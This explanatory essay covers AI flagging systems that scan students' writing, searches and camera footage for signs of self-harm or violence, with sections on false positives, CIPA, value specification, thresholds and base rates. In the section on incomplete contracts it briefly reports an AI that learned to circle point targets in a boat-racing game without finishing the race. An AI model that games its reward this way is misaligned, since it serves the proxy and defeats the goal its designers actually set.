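# AI systems that flag children as at risk: false positives, mission creep and value specification

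## What these systems are and how an alert travels

A flagging system is software that scans the activity or images of minors and sends an alert when it detects signs of danger, usually self-harm, suicide, violence, bullying or abuse. The material it scans ranges from essays, emails and web searches to video from a hallway camera. Each alert is a message about one event and goes to a reviewer, a school official, a parent or a police officer.

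In the United States, private companies sell these systems to school districts. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) reports that purchases have risen every year since 2013. Early products gathered public social media posts from the area around a school. Newer ones work inside school-issued accounts and laptops, and most of their makers advertise that they use artificial intelligence. Districts usually say they want to prevent suicides, shootings and cyberbullying, goals that few people dispute. But before software can act on a goal like "keep students safe", someone has to translate it into categories, labels, thresholds and responses. This translation is called value specification, and it determines which children an adult hears about.

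### From a typed sentence to a decision

Suppose a ninth-grader, at home at 9 p.m., opens a document on her school account and types, "I don't want to be here anymore."

The system first has to collect the sentence. Some vendors install software on the school's laptops or add an extension to the browser. O'Daffer and colleagues found that schools more often give the vendor access to the accounts they run for students. A system with this access may scan the sentence even if the girl typed it on her family's own computer or never sent it to anyone. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) discusses *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, a case in which an email draft written off campus became grounds for punishment.

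The system then scores the text. The simplest method compares it with a list of words and phrases. A list containing "kill myself" would miss her sentence, while one containing "don't want to be here" would catch it but also match many complaints about maths lessons. A statistical model trained on labelled examples instead gives the sentence a score, which is roughly an estimate of how likely it is to belong in a category such as self-harm. Both methods rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger, because software cannot observe an intention. Someone also has to set a threshold, the score above which the system sends an alert. If the girl is in danger and her sentence scores below the threshold, the result is a false negative, a real danger that produces no alert.

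Above the threshold, a person at the vendor or the school may check the flag before anyone acts on it. Lightspeed Systems, one of the larger vendors, employs its own reviewers. Its chief of staff, Amy Bennett, said that the company combines AI with "trained human Safety Specialists" to keep false alerts down. She was responding to an article by a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a US free-speech organisation. If a vendor has no reviewers, the first person to see the flag works for the school.

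The alert usually includes the student's name and the flagged content. Most vendors also provide a dashboard where staff can track their response to each alert, and most will send alerts after hours to administrators the school has chosen.

Then somebody has to decide what to do. A counsellor who opens the document might find that the sentence is dialogue from a short story, and close the alert. She might phone the parents, or wait and talk to the girl in the morning. Or she might escalate the alert by passing it to someone with more power to intervene, such as an administrator or the police. At nine in the evening the choice is harder, because the person on call may never have met the girl and may have little more than a name and seven words.

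### The kinds of system and who sells them

Systems that scan documents and messages, sold by vendors such as Gaggle, Bark and ManagedMethods, follow the path just described. Web and search monitoring, sold by GoGuardian, Lightspeed and Securly, tracks the pages students visit and the terms they search for. People often confuse it with web filtering, which blocks a page and may do nothing more. Monitoring links the flagged activity to a named student and alerts the school. Most of these companies offer both message scanning and web monitoring, so the categories overlap a good deal.

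Social media monitoring typically covers students' public posts, including those made off campus on their own phones. Navigate360 and Safer Schools Together sell this monitoring. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) reports that Chicago's public schools have watched students' accounts for worrying behaviour that could lead to consequences at school.

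Weapon detection software from companies such as ZeroEyes and Omnilert scans security footage, rather than text, for the shape of a gun. An alert can bring armed police to a school within minutes. The steps are otherwise much the same as in text monitoring. An image match serves as the proxy, a threshold determines what counts as a match, and a person may or may not look at the picture before the alert goes out.

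O'Daffer and colleagues produced the first detailed survey of the industry that scans students' online activity. They searched a database of government purchasing records and a catalogue of educational software, found 169 candidate companies, and cut the list to the 14 that scanned students' online activity, marketed the service to schools and tied alerts to individual students. Between February and June 2024 they saved what each company said on its website. Two coders independently labelled the material using 40 codes and settled every disagreement by discussion.

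Twelve of the 14 companies said they monitor students around the clock, wherever the student is. Ten said they use AI to flag activity, and the other four mentioned an automated method without saying what it was. Only six mentioned a human team that reviews the automated flags. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, said their own staff may contact the police after hours "as needed". Besides alerts about single events, four companies gave each student a running "wellness" or "risk" score. Thirteen published no prices.

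As the researchers acknowledge, these counts describe marketing, and a company's website can leave out things the company does. For example, the study lists Gaggle among the companies without a human review team, yet also records that Gaggle's staff respond to crises and may call the police, which seems unlikely unless a person looks at the alert. The count of six in 14 is probably best read as the number of companies that advertise human review. The figure for round-the-clock monitoring has a different weakness, because it describes what a district can buy, and a district may switch part of the monitoring off.

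### How widespread they are

The best recent figures on use come from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit whose yearly surveys are also the main source on what happens to students after an alert. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports CDT's surveys for the 2024–25 school year, which covered 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12, and 1,030 high school students. In the surveys, 89 percent of teachers and 87 percent of students said their school monitors student activity. The teachers' figure has stayed at 88 or 89 percent for four years, so the market among older students looks close to saturated.

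Only half of the parents said yes. A quarter said no and a quarter were not sure. Given the teachers' answers, many of the parents who said no were probably wrong.

The 89 percent figure is a share of teachers, not schools, and the survey defined monitoring broadly enough to include programs that record when a student logs in or let a teacher see the screens in her classroom. Some of those programs never send anyone an alert about self-harm. The Knight Institute's article cites a lower *New York Times* estimate that nearly half of all K-12 students are subject to systems able to scan what they type. The two numbers are compatible because the newspaper's figure includes younger children and covers a narrower kind of software. Thirty-six percent of teachers said their school had some kind of weapons detection system, but the wording does not separate cameras from walk-through scanners.

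Among teachers whose schools monitor students, 90 percent said the monitoring covers school-issued devices and 29 percent said it covers students' personal ones. Half said it runs only during school hours, while 39 percent said it continues outside them. Since 12 of 14 companies offer round-the-clock coverage, either districts limit what they buy or teachers do not know the settings. Mission creep is the spread of a system beyond the purposes, people, places or times for which it was approved. Evening and weekend scanning may be an example, depending on what the district's school board originally agreed to.

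Children now do much of their writing and browsing on school devices. In a 2026 survey by the school technology association CoSN, reported by K-12 Dive, 90 percent of districts had one-device-per-student programmes for middle schools and 88 percent had them for high schools. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that students with no other computer, who are more likely to come from poor families, use the monitored device for more of their private activity.

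### Does federal law require this?

Districts and vendors often say that monitoring is mandatory. In her statement, Bennett said that monitoring on district devices is "required by federal law" under the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA). Districts have told researchers much the same. THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021) quotes one district that wanted "a lot of granular control" over student activity to comply.

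Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) in 2000. It applies to schools and libraries that receive discounts on internet access through the federal E-Rate programme. According to the FCC's guide, *Children’s Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, they must block or filter images that are obscene, child pornography or, on computers that minors use, harmful to minors. They must also hold a public hearing or meeting before adopting an internet safety policy. Schools, but not libraries, must include "monitoring the online activities of minors" in that policy.

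The statute does not define monitoring, and the dispute is over what the word means. Laird and Venzke (2021) argue against the vendors' reading in *Comments of the Center for Democracy & Technology*, a filing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers E-Rate. They rely first on a disclaimer in the same legislation that nothing in it requires "the tracking of Internet use by any identifiable minor or adult user". They also cite the Senate debate, in which Patrick Leahy pictured computers in a main reading room, with adults walking past and looking over children's shoulders. As the Center for Democracy & Technology has also argued, software that scans messages and documents in the cloud came long after the law, so Congress can hardly have had it in mind.

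The text of CIPA gives the vendors' reading some support. Schools must do some form of monitoring, and their safety policies must address the security of minors who use email and chat. One senator's remark also does not settle what a statute means. But CIPA expressly does not require tracking of identifiable users, and the products in O'Daffer and colleagues' study all link alerts to a named student. CIPA does not forbid such tracking, so a district may be free under CIPA to buy a flagging system, but it has weak grounds for claiming that the law required it to.

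The belief still has practical effects. Laird and Venzke note that Minneapolis schools spent $355,000 on a tool that scans students' emails, chats and files, and that schools cannot use the FCC's funds to pay for CIPA compliance. They also object that some monitoring tools disproportionately flag posts by students of colour. This kind of effect is called disparate impact, which means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intent.

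In June 2026, the FCC's *Ensuring Children's Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026) invited comment on what "monitoring the online activities of minors" means and on the privacy problems it raises. It also asks whether CIPA, which the agency currently applies only to devices that schools and libraries own, should cover any device that connects through their networks. That reading would bring students' own phones under the law whenever they join the school's Wi-Fi. According to a summary by the school superintendents' association, AASA (2026), the notice is only a proposal and none of its changes are in effect.

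### Three things people call a false alarm

A false positive, or false alarm, is an alert about a case that does not involve the danger the system is meant to find. In everyday use, "false alarm" refers to three rather different events.

Sometimes the detector misclassifies the content. The Knight Institute's article describes public records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation that show systems flagging visits to the text of Genesis on a Bible website, though nothing on the page suggested that a child was at risk.

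Other alerts are triggered by text that really is about self-harm, even though the student is not in danger. The same records include a flagged page of *Romeo and Juliet*, which contains two suicides. A self-harm detector could classify that text correctly and still misjudge a student reading it for English class. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Orwell’s Classroom*, a report by an advocacy group, describes a more painful example. Gaggle flagged a thirteen-year-old who had written, in a school assignment, about a past suicide attempt and the therapy that followed. School officials reacted as though he were in crisis, but he was not. A system that only read the words more accurately might still have raised this alert, because he really had written about suicide.

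The last kind is a real concern that needs no action. For example, the girl with the unfinished document may be having suicidal thoughts, but her parents know and she saw her therapist that afternoon. The counsellor may call the alert a false alarm because she learned nothing new from it, but strictly it is correct, since the danger was present.

Every accuracy figure in this field depends on what counts as a correct alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and sensitivity is the share of real dangers that produce an alert. Suppose that of 100 alerts, 10 are misreadings, 60 involve alarming words but no danger, 10 involve real concerns already being handled, and 20 call for someone to step in. A vendor that counts only misreadings as errors can report a precision of 90 percent. If an alert is correct only when a student was in danger, precision is 30 percent. A counsellor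 who counts only the alerts that required her to act would put it at 20 percent.

The number of alerts a school should expect depends on the flag rate, which is the share of students or scanned items that produce an alert in a stated period. None of these percentages is a flag rate. The flag rate depends partly on the threshold and partly on the base rate, which is how common the danger is among everyone scanned.

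## How "keep students safe" becomes a rule a machine can apply

The threshold is one of several choices that turn "keep students safe" into working software. Somebody also has to decide which harms count, what the software should treat as a sign of each one, who labels the examples it learns from, and what happens after an alert goes out. Vendors make most of these choices, districts and legislatures make a few, and students and their parents make almost none.

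In September 2021 three US senators sent Gaggle questions about its monitoring, and the company replied with a letter describing its choices in some detail (Gaggle, 2021). Public records and interviews with former staff add detail to parts of that account and contradict others.

### Choosing the harms and the responses

Gaggle told the senators that its monitoring aims to do "one thing and one thing only", which is to stop students from harming themselves or others. By its own figures, about 235,000 of its roughly 360,000 alerts in the 2020–21 school year concerned suicide, self-harm or violence, but the other third concerned nudity and sexual content, drugs and alcohol, harassment and a few rarer things. The company's history probably explains some of this wider scope. Its founder, Jeff Patterson, started out in 1999 selling student email accounts that schools could monitor for pornography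 and swearing, according to *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives* (Keierleber, 2022).

The company also ranks the harms by urgency. Its staff email the district about a worrying item and phone if they see an immediate threat. Sexual content led to a phone call in about 11 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for suicide and self-harm and under 4 percent for violence. Sexual images of children may account for much of the difference, since federal law requires the company to report them. Still, a parent who heard that the software was there to prevent suicide might not expect sexual content to prompt calls more often.

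Gaggle asks the police to make a wellness check if a child's life seems to be in imminent danger and three attempts to reach the district fail. Before that point, the district decides who takes Gaggle's calls, and it could choose a counsellor or a principal. In Minneapolis, the alerts went to the head of security, Jason Matlock, according to The 74's *What Minneapolis Public Schools learned from six months of monitoring student communications* (2021). Legislatures sometimes dictate the response. A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately.

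Families had little say in Minneapolis. A week after the pandemic closed its schools, the district signed a six-month contract with Gaggle for $99,603 and skipped its normal procurement rules, so parents could object only afterwards. Nathaniel Genene, who represented students on the school board, found out when friends texted him to ask if it was true. Opting out is not much of a remedy either. Gaggle told BuzzFeed News for *Revealed*, a 2019 investigation based on company documents, that a student who opts out cannot use the technology the school provides.

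### Who labels the examples

A statistical model learns what "concerning" means from examples that people have labelled. Gaggle told the senators that an average training set holds 45 million items, each marked by its safety team as concerning or not relevant. With only those two labels, a suicide note and an essay about recovering from a suicide attempt could easily get the same label.

Gaggle's letter to the senators credits a "highly trained content review team". But Keierleber interviewed eight former moderators, and the contractors he spoke to had no background in mental health or school safety. Gaggle had hired them without an interview, and they felt pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. As many as 600 contractors, many of them paid $10 an hour, did the first round of review, alongside about two dozen employees. Gaggle replied that contractors make only a first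 pass and send on anything doubtful.

Gaggle did not tell the senators what share of the labels came from contractors. At 300 items an hour, 45 million labels would take 150,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for two dozen people, so contractors probably did most of the labelling.

The labellers also had no settled definition of danger. Molly McElligott, a former employee, said moderators were judged against "our managers' opinions of what is concerning and what is not". When she raised a possible sexual relationship between a child and an adult, she was told she was being overdramatic. If decisions like that end up in the training data, the model will apply the managers' opinions to millions of other messages.

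### What the proxy measures

Social scientists have long had terms for this problem, and Jacobs and Wallach brought them into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, socioeconomic status or, here, the danger a child is in. People measure it by inferring it from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people blame on biased software come from a mismatch between the construct and the measure used in its place, and that designers miss the mismatch because they treat the two as the same.

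In American healthcare, for example, software that picked patients for extra care used the cost of their past treatment as a proxy for how much care they needed. Black patients often had less access to treatment, so they had cost less than white patients who were equally ill. A model could therefore predict costs perfectly and still choose the wrong patients. In one model that used this proxy, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black.

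Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, several of which apply to flagging systems. Content validity, for example, requires the proxy to cover the whole construct and nothing else. A system that reads school accounts doesn't cover the whole construct, because some students in danger never write about it there.

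A proxy lacks discriminant validity when it accidentally picks up a construct other than the one it is meant to measure. The 74 found that Gaggle had flagged "feel depressed" in a social-emotional learning document called "SEL Journal" and "suicidal" in a "mental health problems workbook". In those documents, the words were a better sign that a student had done the assignment than that the student was in danger.

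Predictive validity requires evidence from outside the measurement, such as a clinician's assessment or a later hospital visit. Gaggle tests each new model on 25 million more items that people have labelled. This test measures how closely the model agrees with the labels, which Jacobs and Wallach distinguish from predictive validity. Gaggle also told the senators that schools do not send back information about specific students, so the company does not learn whether a child was in danger unless a district calls.

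Researchers now apply the same ideas to newer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses them to examine language models that grade the output of other models, and distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Word lists can produce both kinds. Random misreadings affect all students, but a list containing a phrase used in mental health coursework will produce the same false flags every time a class reaches that unit. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes how reliability problems compound from one stage to the next in automated evaluations of AI agents. A flagging system also has stages, and a bad label at the start can affect all of them, though people handle some of the stages and can catch a mistake if they have more than 12 seconds to review it.

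### Where the threshold should lie

Suppose the software could give each passage a trustworthy probability, p, that the student who wrote it is in danger. Trustworthy means, for example, that 5 percent of the passages scored at 5 percent come from students in danger. Let C_FP measure how bad a false positive is and C_FN how bad a false negative is.

An alert is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Staying silent is a mistake only if there is danger, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Sending the alert is the cheaper choice when

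p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false alarm is as bad as missing a child in danger, the threshold for flagging a child is a 50 percent probability of danger. The threshold falls to about 9 percent if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, about 1 percent if it is 100 times as bad, and just under 0.1 percent if it is 1,000 times as bad.

To see what that last figure means, take 10,000 passages that each have a 0.2 percent chance of coming from a student in danger. About 20 of the students are in danger and 9,980 are not. Count each false alarm as one unit of harm and each missed child as 1,000. Alerting on every passage causes 9,980 units of harm, while staying silent leads to 20,000. Under these weights, the system should send all 10,000 alerts, even though 99.8 percent of them will be wrong. The error rate alone therefore doesn't show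 that the system departs from its stated values. A critic would have to dispute the weight of 1,000 or what went into it.

Flags on passages that score far above the threshold will be correct more often, so the system's overall precision also depends on how the scores are spread and how rare the danger is.

By the same formula, any threshold t implies that a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone intended it. A vendor that sends alerts when the estimated probability of danger reaches 2 percent is treating a missed child as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Word lists involve a cruder form of the same judgement, because adding a word only makes sense if enough of its uses come from students in danger.

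Vendors and districts tend to discuss this choice in general terms, and each attributes it to the other. Patterson told Keierleber that the algorithm errs on the side of caution because district leaders are "so concerned about students". Matlock, the customer, told The 74 that "the system is always going to err on the side of caution". Districts do have some control. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press story, reports that officials in Lawrence, Kansas, adjusted their settings after Gaggle mistook a photography class's pictures for nudity.

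### Whose costs count

The formula uses one number, C_FP, for the harm done by a false alarm, but that harm varies from person to person. A security chief loses a few minutes reading an email, while the student may find out that a stranger has read her journal or that her parents now know something she had not told them.

The consequences can be far worse if police get involved. Lurye describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, and Gaggle flagged it. According to her mother, police arrested and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Patterson said the school had not used Gaggle as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment".

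*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of child-related AI incidents, includes a case in which armed police handcuffed a Baltimore-area student because a weapon detector had mistaken his bag of chips for a gun. The review classes this as a loss of rights and freedoms rather than physical harm, because he was not injured. A district that counted only injuries would record no harm from that mistake.

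Such omissions can change the threshold substantially. Suppose again that a false alarm does one unit of harm, in staff time, and a missed case does 1,000. If the average false alarm also does the student 19 units of harm in lost privacy and trust, C_FP rises to 20 and the threshold rises from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent. The same software should then ignore every passage that scores between those two figures.

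Concern about legal liability gives districts a reason to buy student surveillance tools. Gaggle attached two template announcements to its letter to the senators, one for parents and one for the press. Both end by praising the company for helping districts "avoid tragedies and save lives", but only the press version adds "while also protecting their liability". Keierleber (2022) reported in *Trevor Project to Refund Donation From Student Surveillance Company* that the Trevor Project, a charity that works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people, has also said that districts buy these tools "to avoid liability issues".

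A district might understandably lean towards more alerts. If a student dies after writing a note on a school account, the family may sue and reporters will ask who had read it. Most false alarms end with an awkward conversation. They can also lead to lawsuits, like those that students in Lawrence and the Tennessee girl's parents brought against their school systems, but such cases are probably a small fraction of the total. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (Veitch, Shem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 257 privacy incidents reported by American, British and Australian news outlets. The organisations best placed to prevent the harm had the least incentive to do so.

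### "Gay" and "lesbian" on the word lists

By 2019 Gaggle was checking students' writing against a list that included "gay", "lesbian" and "queer" along with "kill myself" and "heroin", according to BuzzFeed News. The company included the first three words because LGBTQ students are more likely than their classmates to consider suicide, and because other students may use the words to bully them. A spokeswoman, Paget Hetherington, said the words were there to make sure that "these vulnerable students are not being harassed or suffering additional hardships".

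In practice, the words matched a lot of ordinary private writing. One former moderator told Keierleber that he had expected to help stop school shootings and instead "read the chat logs of kids coming out to their friends". Privacy International's *School monitoring software flags LGBTQ+ content as "pornographic"* reports that administrators in Minneapolis told parents, without giving any context, that Gaggle had flagged their children's work for mentioning suicide, "gay" and "lesbian". Such a notice could seriously harm a student who was not out at home, even if nobody at the school intended it.

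The bullying argument looks weak. Teeth Logsdon-Wallace, a transgender student in Minneapolis whose assignment Gaggle had flagged, told Keierleber that he had been called nearly every slur, but that people didn't use "lesbian" to bully anyone. He is only one student, but he knows more about how teenagers insult each other than people at a software company do. A list of slurs would also have been a more obvious way to look for bullying.

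The suicide argument is harder to dismiss, because the difference in risk is real, but it would also justify a policy that hardly anybody would accept. In a Trevor Project survey that Keierleber cites, 14 percent of LGBTQ young people said they had attempted suicide in the past year. Spread evenly over 52 weeks, that is about 0.27 percent a week. If a missed case is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and the formula would trigger a weekly alert about every LGBTQ student in the school, whatever they had written. The calculation leaves out the harm of exposing a student's sexuality to adults, which belongs in C_FP.

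The words lack what Jacobs and Wallach call discriminant validity, because they indicate a student's identity or interests much more reliably than they indicate danger. Gaggle told the senators that its algorithm treats students equally because it reviews anonymous content, but removing names does little for equal treatment if the system searches messages for the word "gay".

The choice may also have legal consequences. In an August 2022 letter to the US Department of Education, fifteen organisations argued that monitoring software expressly coded to flag words related to a protected group "may constitute disparate treatment", according to THE Journal's *Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms* (2022). Disparate treatment, unlike disparate impact, means treating a group differently on purpose.

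In January 2023 Gaggle announced that it would stop flagging "gay" and "lesbian". It credited growing social acceptance of LGBTQ young people rather than criticism of its product, according to a report by The 74 that a Seattle schools blog quoted in *Around the Horn with Public Education* (2023). That explanation fits the company's earlier reasoning poorly. Nearly half of the young people in the Trevor Project's survey, published the year before, said they had seriously considered suicide, so if that risk had been the reason to flag the words, the reason still held. More plausibly, the company had begun, for whatever reason, to give more weight to the harm done by false alarms.

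GoGuardian told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that it had also removed LGBTQ terms from its list. Web filter vendors had already faced much the same argument. Lightspeed dropped a category that blocked sites with LGBTQ content after the ACLU, a civil liberties group, sent demand letters to school districts that used it. Securly changed its filter to stop automatically blocking pages for containing "gay" or "lesbian", according to The Daily Beast's *Schools Have Software That Blocks LGBTQ Sites—but Not the KKK*.

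Deleting words that refer to gay students solved only part of the problem. EFF found that monitoring tools still commonly flagged LGBTQ resources because they contained words like "sex" and "breasts". Many pages about sexual health contain those words, so a tool can still flag what gay students read even if its word list doesn't mention them.

### Cases nobody wrote a rule for

Work on contracts suggests that a more careful vendor could have written a better list, but that some mistakes of this kind are unavoidable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from an idea familiar to economists and lawyers, that people almost never manage to write a complete contract, which would specify what each side must do in every possible circumstance. A farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has probably not agreed on what happens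 if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers face the same difficulty when they write a reward function, the numerical goal that a learning system tries to maximise. They conclude that misspecified goals are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets collecting points without finishing the race.

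A school flagging system need not have a reward function, but its labels and thresholds serve a similar purpose, and most of the paper's reasons for incomplete contracts apply to it. People fail to imagine every case. In Lawrence, for example, a student triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Covering more cases costs money, and a word list is cheaper than a careful reading. Some things, such as a student's intention, cannot be put into a contract because nobody can verify them.

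People sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to revise it. Districts also revise how they use flagging systems, though often only after something has gone wrong. According to EFF, one district renewed its contract with Gaggle but removed the software from student journalists' devices after a campaign.

Contracts work despite their gaps because courts, customs and common sense fill them in. In a school, whoever opens the alert does much of this. A counsellor who knows that the class is writing short stories can supply a fact that nobody programmed into the system. A law or district policy that sends certain alerts straight to the police therefore bypasses the person most likely to notice that the rule does not fit the case.

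The comparison is limited because the student, unlike the farmer and his customer, never agreed to the contract and can't renegotiate it. The agreement is between the vendor and the district, even though it is mostly about her. Contractualism, a tradition in moral philosophy, judges a rule by whether the people it affects could reasonably accept it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, applies that tradition to AI. By that standard, a district would need to find out what students think of the rule before the software starts reading their chats.

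### Are many false alarms a fair price for a life?

People who defend these systems usually accept that most alerts lead nowhere. Matlock told The 74 that he would take the system "if it saved one kid", or if it helped a single caregiver or family. He was thinking of a case in which Gaggle found a student's suicide note in the middle of the night and he phoned the parents, who knew that their child was struggling but not how badly. Anne Costello, a school board member in Lawrence, said that "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good".

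Gaggle, the vendor, believes that its phone calls in 2020–21 saved at least 1,400 lives, which is about one life for every 257 of its 360,000 alerts. If those numbers are right and the other 256 alerts led only to awkward conversations, most people would probably consider the alerts worthwhile, and the formula would support that conclusion.

But the formula holds only if an alert to a child in danger always prevents the harm. If it does so only a fraction e of the time, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + e × C_FN). If a missed case is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and an alert helps one time in 10, the threshold rises from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. A report by Sara Collins and colleagues for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warned that identifying students at risk without other support will at best achieve nothing, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended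 Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software*. Gaggle's count of lives saved does not establish e, because some of those students might have survived anyway. The company told BuzzFeed News in 2019 that it counts a life as saved if a district says so, or if the student had written down a definite plan.

"A life against some embarrassment" may be the wrong comparison, because false alarms may also lead to deaths. Jennifer Mathis of the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law told The 74 that most students who are found out this way "are not going to share anything anymore". If one false alarm in 100 led a student to hide a later crisis that somebody would otherwise have caught, and a missed crisis counts as 1,000 units, that would add 10 units to the harm counted for each false alarm. The one-in-100 rate is only an illustration, since nobody in these debates has offered a measured one.

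The formula treats each alert separately, but the people who read the alerts have limited time. One of Gaggle's former contractors told Keierleber that he was glad when harmless items came up, because he could dismiss them quickly and spend a little longer on the ones that needed it. Another, Conor Scott, said that "99% of the time" the algorithm flagged mundane things such as sunsets and essays about the Second World War. Past some point, lowering the threshold could make reviewers miss more children in danger. Vendors seem to recognise this problem, since GoGuardian (2025) advertises that its algorithms reduce false positives.

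Taken literally, "if it saved one kid" makes C_FN infinite, which puts the threshold at zero, so the system would send an alert about every student every day. Matlock presumably does not want that, so he must have some limit in mind on how many false alerts are acceptable for each child saved. The useful argument is about what that limit should be.

The case for over-alerting is strongest when the response is gentle. With the harm of a missed case still set at 1,000 units, acting on a 0.1 percent chance is reasonable if an alert leads to a quiet word with a counsellor and a false alarm does one unit of harm. If an alert leads to a police visit and a false alarm does 200 units of harm, the threshold should be about 17 percent. Gaggle's distinction between emails and phone calls partly follows this logic. But the company cannot control what a school does with an email, and the eighth-grader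 in Tennessee went to jail over a message that Gaggle's founder thought called for a conversation.

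## Why screening for rare dangers produces mostly false alarms

A district needs to know how many false alarms and missed children to expect, however it weighs one against the other. Those numbers depend heavily on the base rate, the share of children who are actually at risk, and they tend to surprise people.

In a hypothetical district of 20,000 students, 20 are in imminent danger in a given month. A detector with a sensitivity of 80 percent flags 16 of them. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags about 200 of the 19,980 students who are not in danger. Only 16 of the roughly 216 flags are correct, so the detector's precision is about 7 percent.

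Bayes' rule gives the same answer, and works for any set of rates:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The probability that a flag is correct is the share of all students whom the detector flags correctly, divided by the share it flags at all. With a base rate of 0.1 percent, 999 students could produce a false flag for every one who could produce a true flag.

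Overall accuracy, though commonly used, is a poor measure of this detector. It classifies 99 percent of students correctly, but software that never sent an alert would classify 99.9 percent correctly. Even if the detector caught all 20 students, its precision would be only 9 percent. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.08 percent.

Now suppose human reviewers check every flag, passing on 90 percent of the true ones and, by mistake, 20 percent of the false ones. About 14 true alerts and 40 false ones reach the school. Precision rises to about 26 percent, but overall sensitivity falls to 72 percent, because reviewers dismiss one or two of the 16 students the detector found and cannot recover the four it missed.

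Odds make it easier to see what each step contributes. Before any flag, the odds that a student is in danger are 1 to 999. The detector flags students in danger 80 times as often as it flags others (a likelihood ratio of 80), so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 12. Reviewers forward true flags 4.5 times as often as false ones, which raises the odds to about 1 to 3. Both steps are quite informative, but danger is so rare that most of the alerts reviewers forward are still false.

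In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, and found likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. They then calculated the precision of an algorithm with a ratio of 10, meaning the share of people it flags who are true cases. Among people discharged from hospital after harming themselves, 16 percent of whom do so again within a year, precision would be 66 percent. In the general population, where about 0.01 percent of people die by suicide in a year, it would be 0.1 percent. They concluded that these algorithms are not accurate enough for screening. A system that flags children could have a better ratio, because recognising a suicide note is probably easier than predicting a death from medical records, but it also scans a general population,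 where true cases are rare.

### Counting messages instead of students

The example applies the 1 percent false positive rate to students, but most flagging systems score individual messages, documents and searches. Suppose each of the 20,000 students produces 500 such items a month, or 10 million in all, and each student in danger writes two that reveal it. With the same 80 percent sensitivity and 1 percent false positive rate, the detector flags 32 of the 40 revealing items and about 100,000 harmless ones, so precision drops to 0.03 percent.

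If the errors fell at random, more than 99 percent of students would be falsely flagged at least once during the month. In practice the share would be lower because errors cluster. A student writing a murder mystery, for example, will set off the detector repeatedly. To get back to 200 false flags a month, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless item in 50,000.

Scoring individual items, such as messages, improves sensitivity. If a detector catches 80 percent of revealing messages and its misses are independent, it will flag at least one of a student's two revealing messages 96 percent of the time. But an error rate is close to meaningless unless the vendor says whether it refers to students or items.

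### From word lists to language models

Gaggle uses trained models but still checks what it scans against a "blocked-word list", according to *Beyond the Classroom*, a 2026 post from a law journal at Northwestern University.

*Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses* (Ormerod, Patel and Wang, 2023) describes three generations of trained detectors at Cambium Assessment, which runs online school tests. The company's software checks students' typed answers for signs of danger, such as "my dad beats me", and sends the most worrying responses to human reviewers.

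The oldest generation is a "bag of words" model. It gives a word more weight the more often it appears in the response, and less weight the more common it is in other responses, so "the" gets almost no weight. A statistical formula then turns the weights into a score. The model ignores word order, so "I hate school, not myself" and "I hate myself, not school" get the same score.

The next generation, a recurrent neural network, processes the words in order and carries a running memory from one to the next. The newest is a small language model. Its developers trained it on a large amount of general text, and Cambium then trained it further on labelled student responses. It weighs each word using the words around it, which lets it treat "shoot" differently in a threat and in a sentence about basketball.

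Cambium decides what percentage of responses its staff can read and sends them that percentage, starting from the highest scores. It does not set the threshold by weighing the consequences of missed cases and false alarms. The table shows the share of 1,000 alarming responses that each model caught in a test. The last column gives the language model's precision, calculated from Cambium's estimate that 0.012 percent of all responses are alarming.

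| Share of responses sent to reviewers | Bag of words | Recurrent network | Language model | Precision of language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 61.3% | 92.2% | 96.3% | about 23% |
| 0.1% | 69.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% | about 12% |
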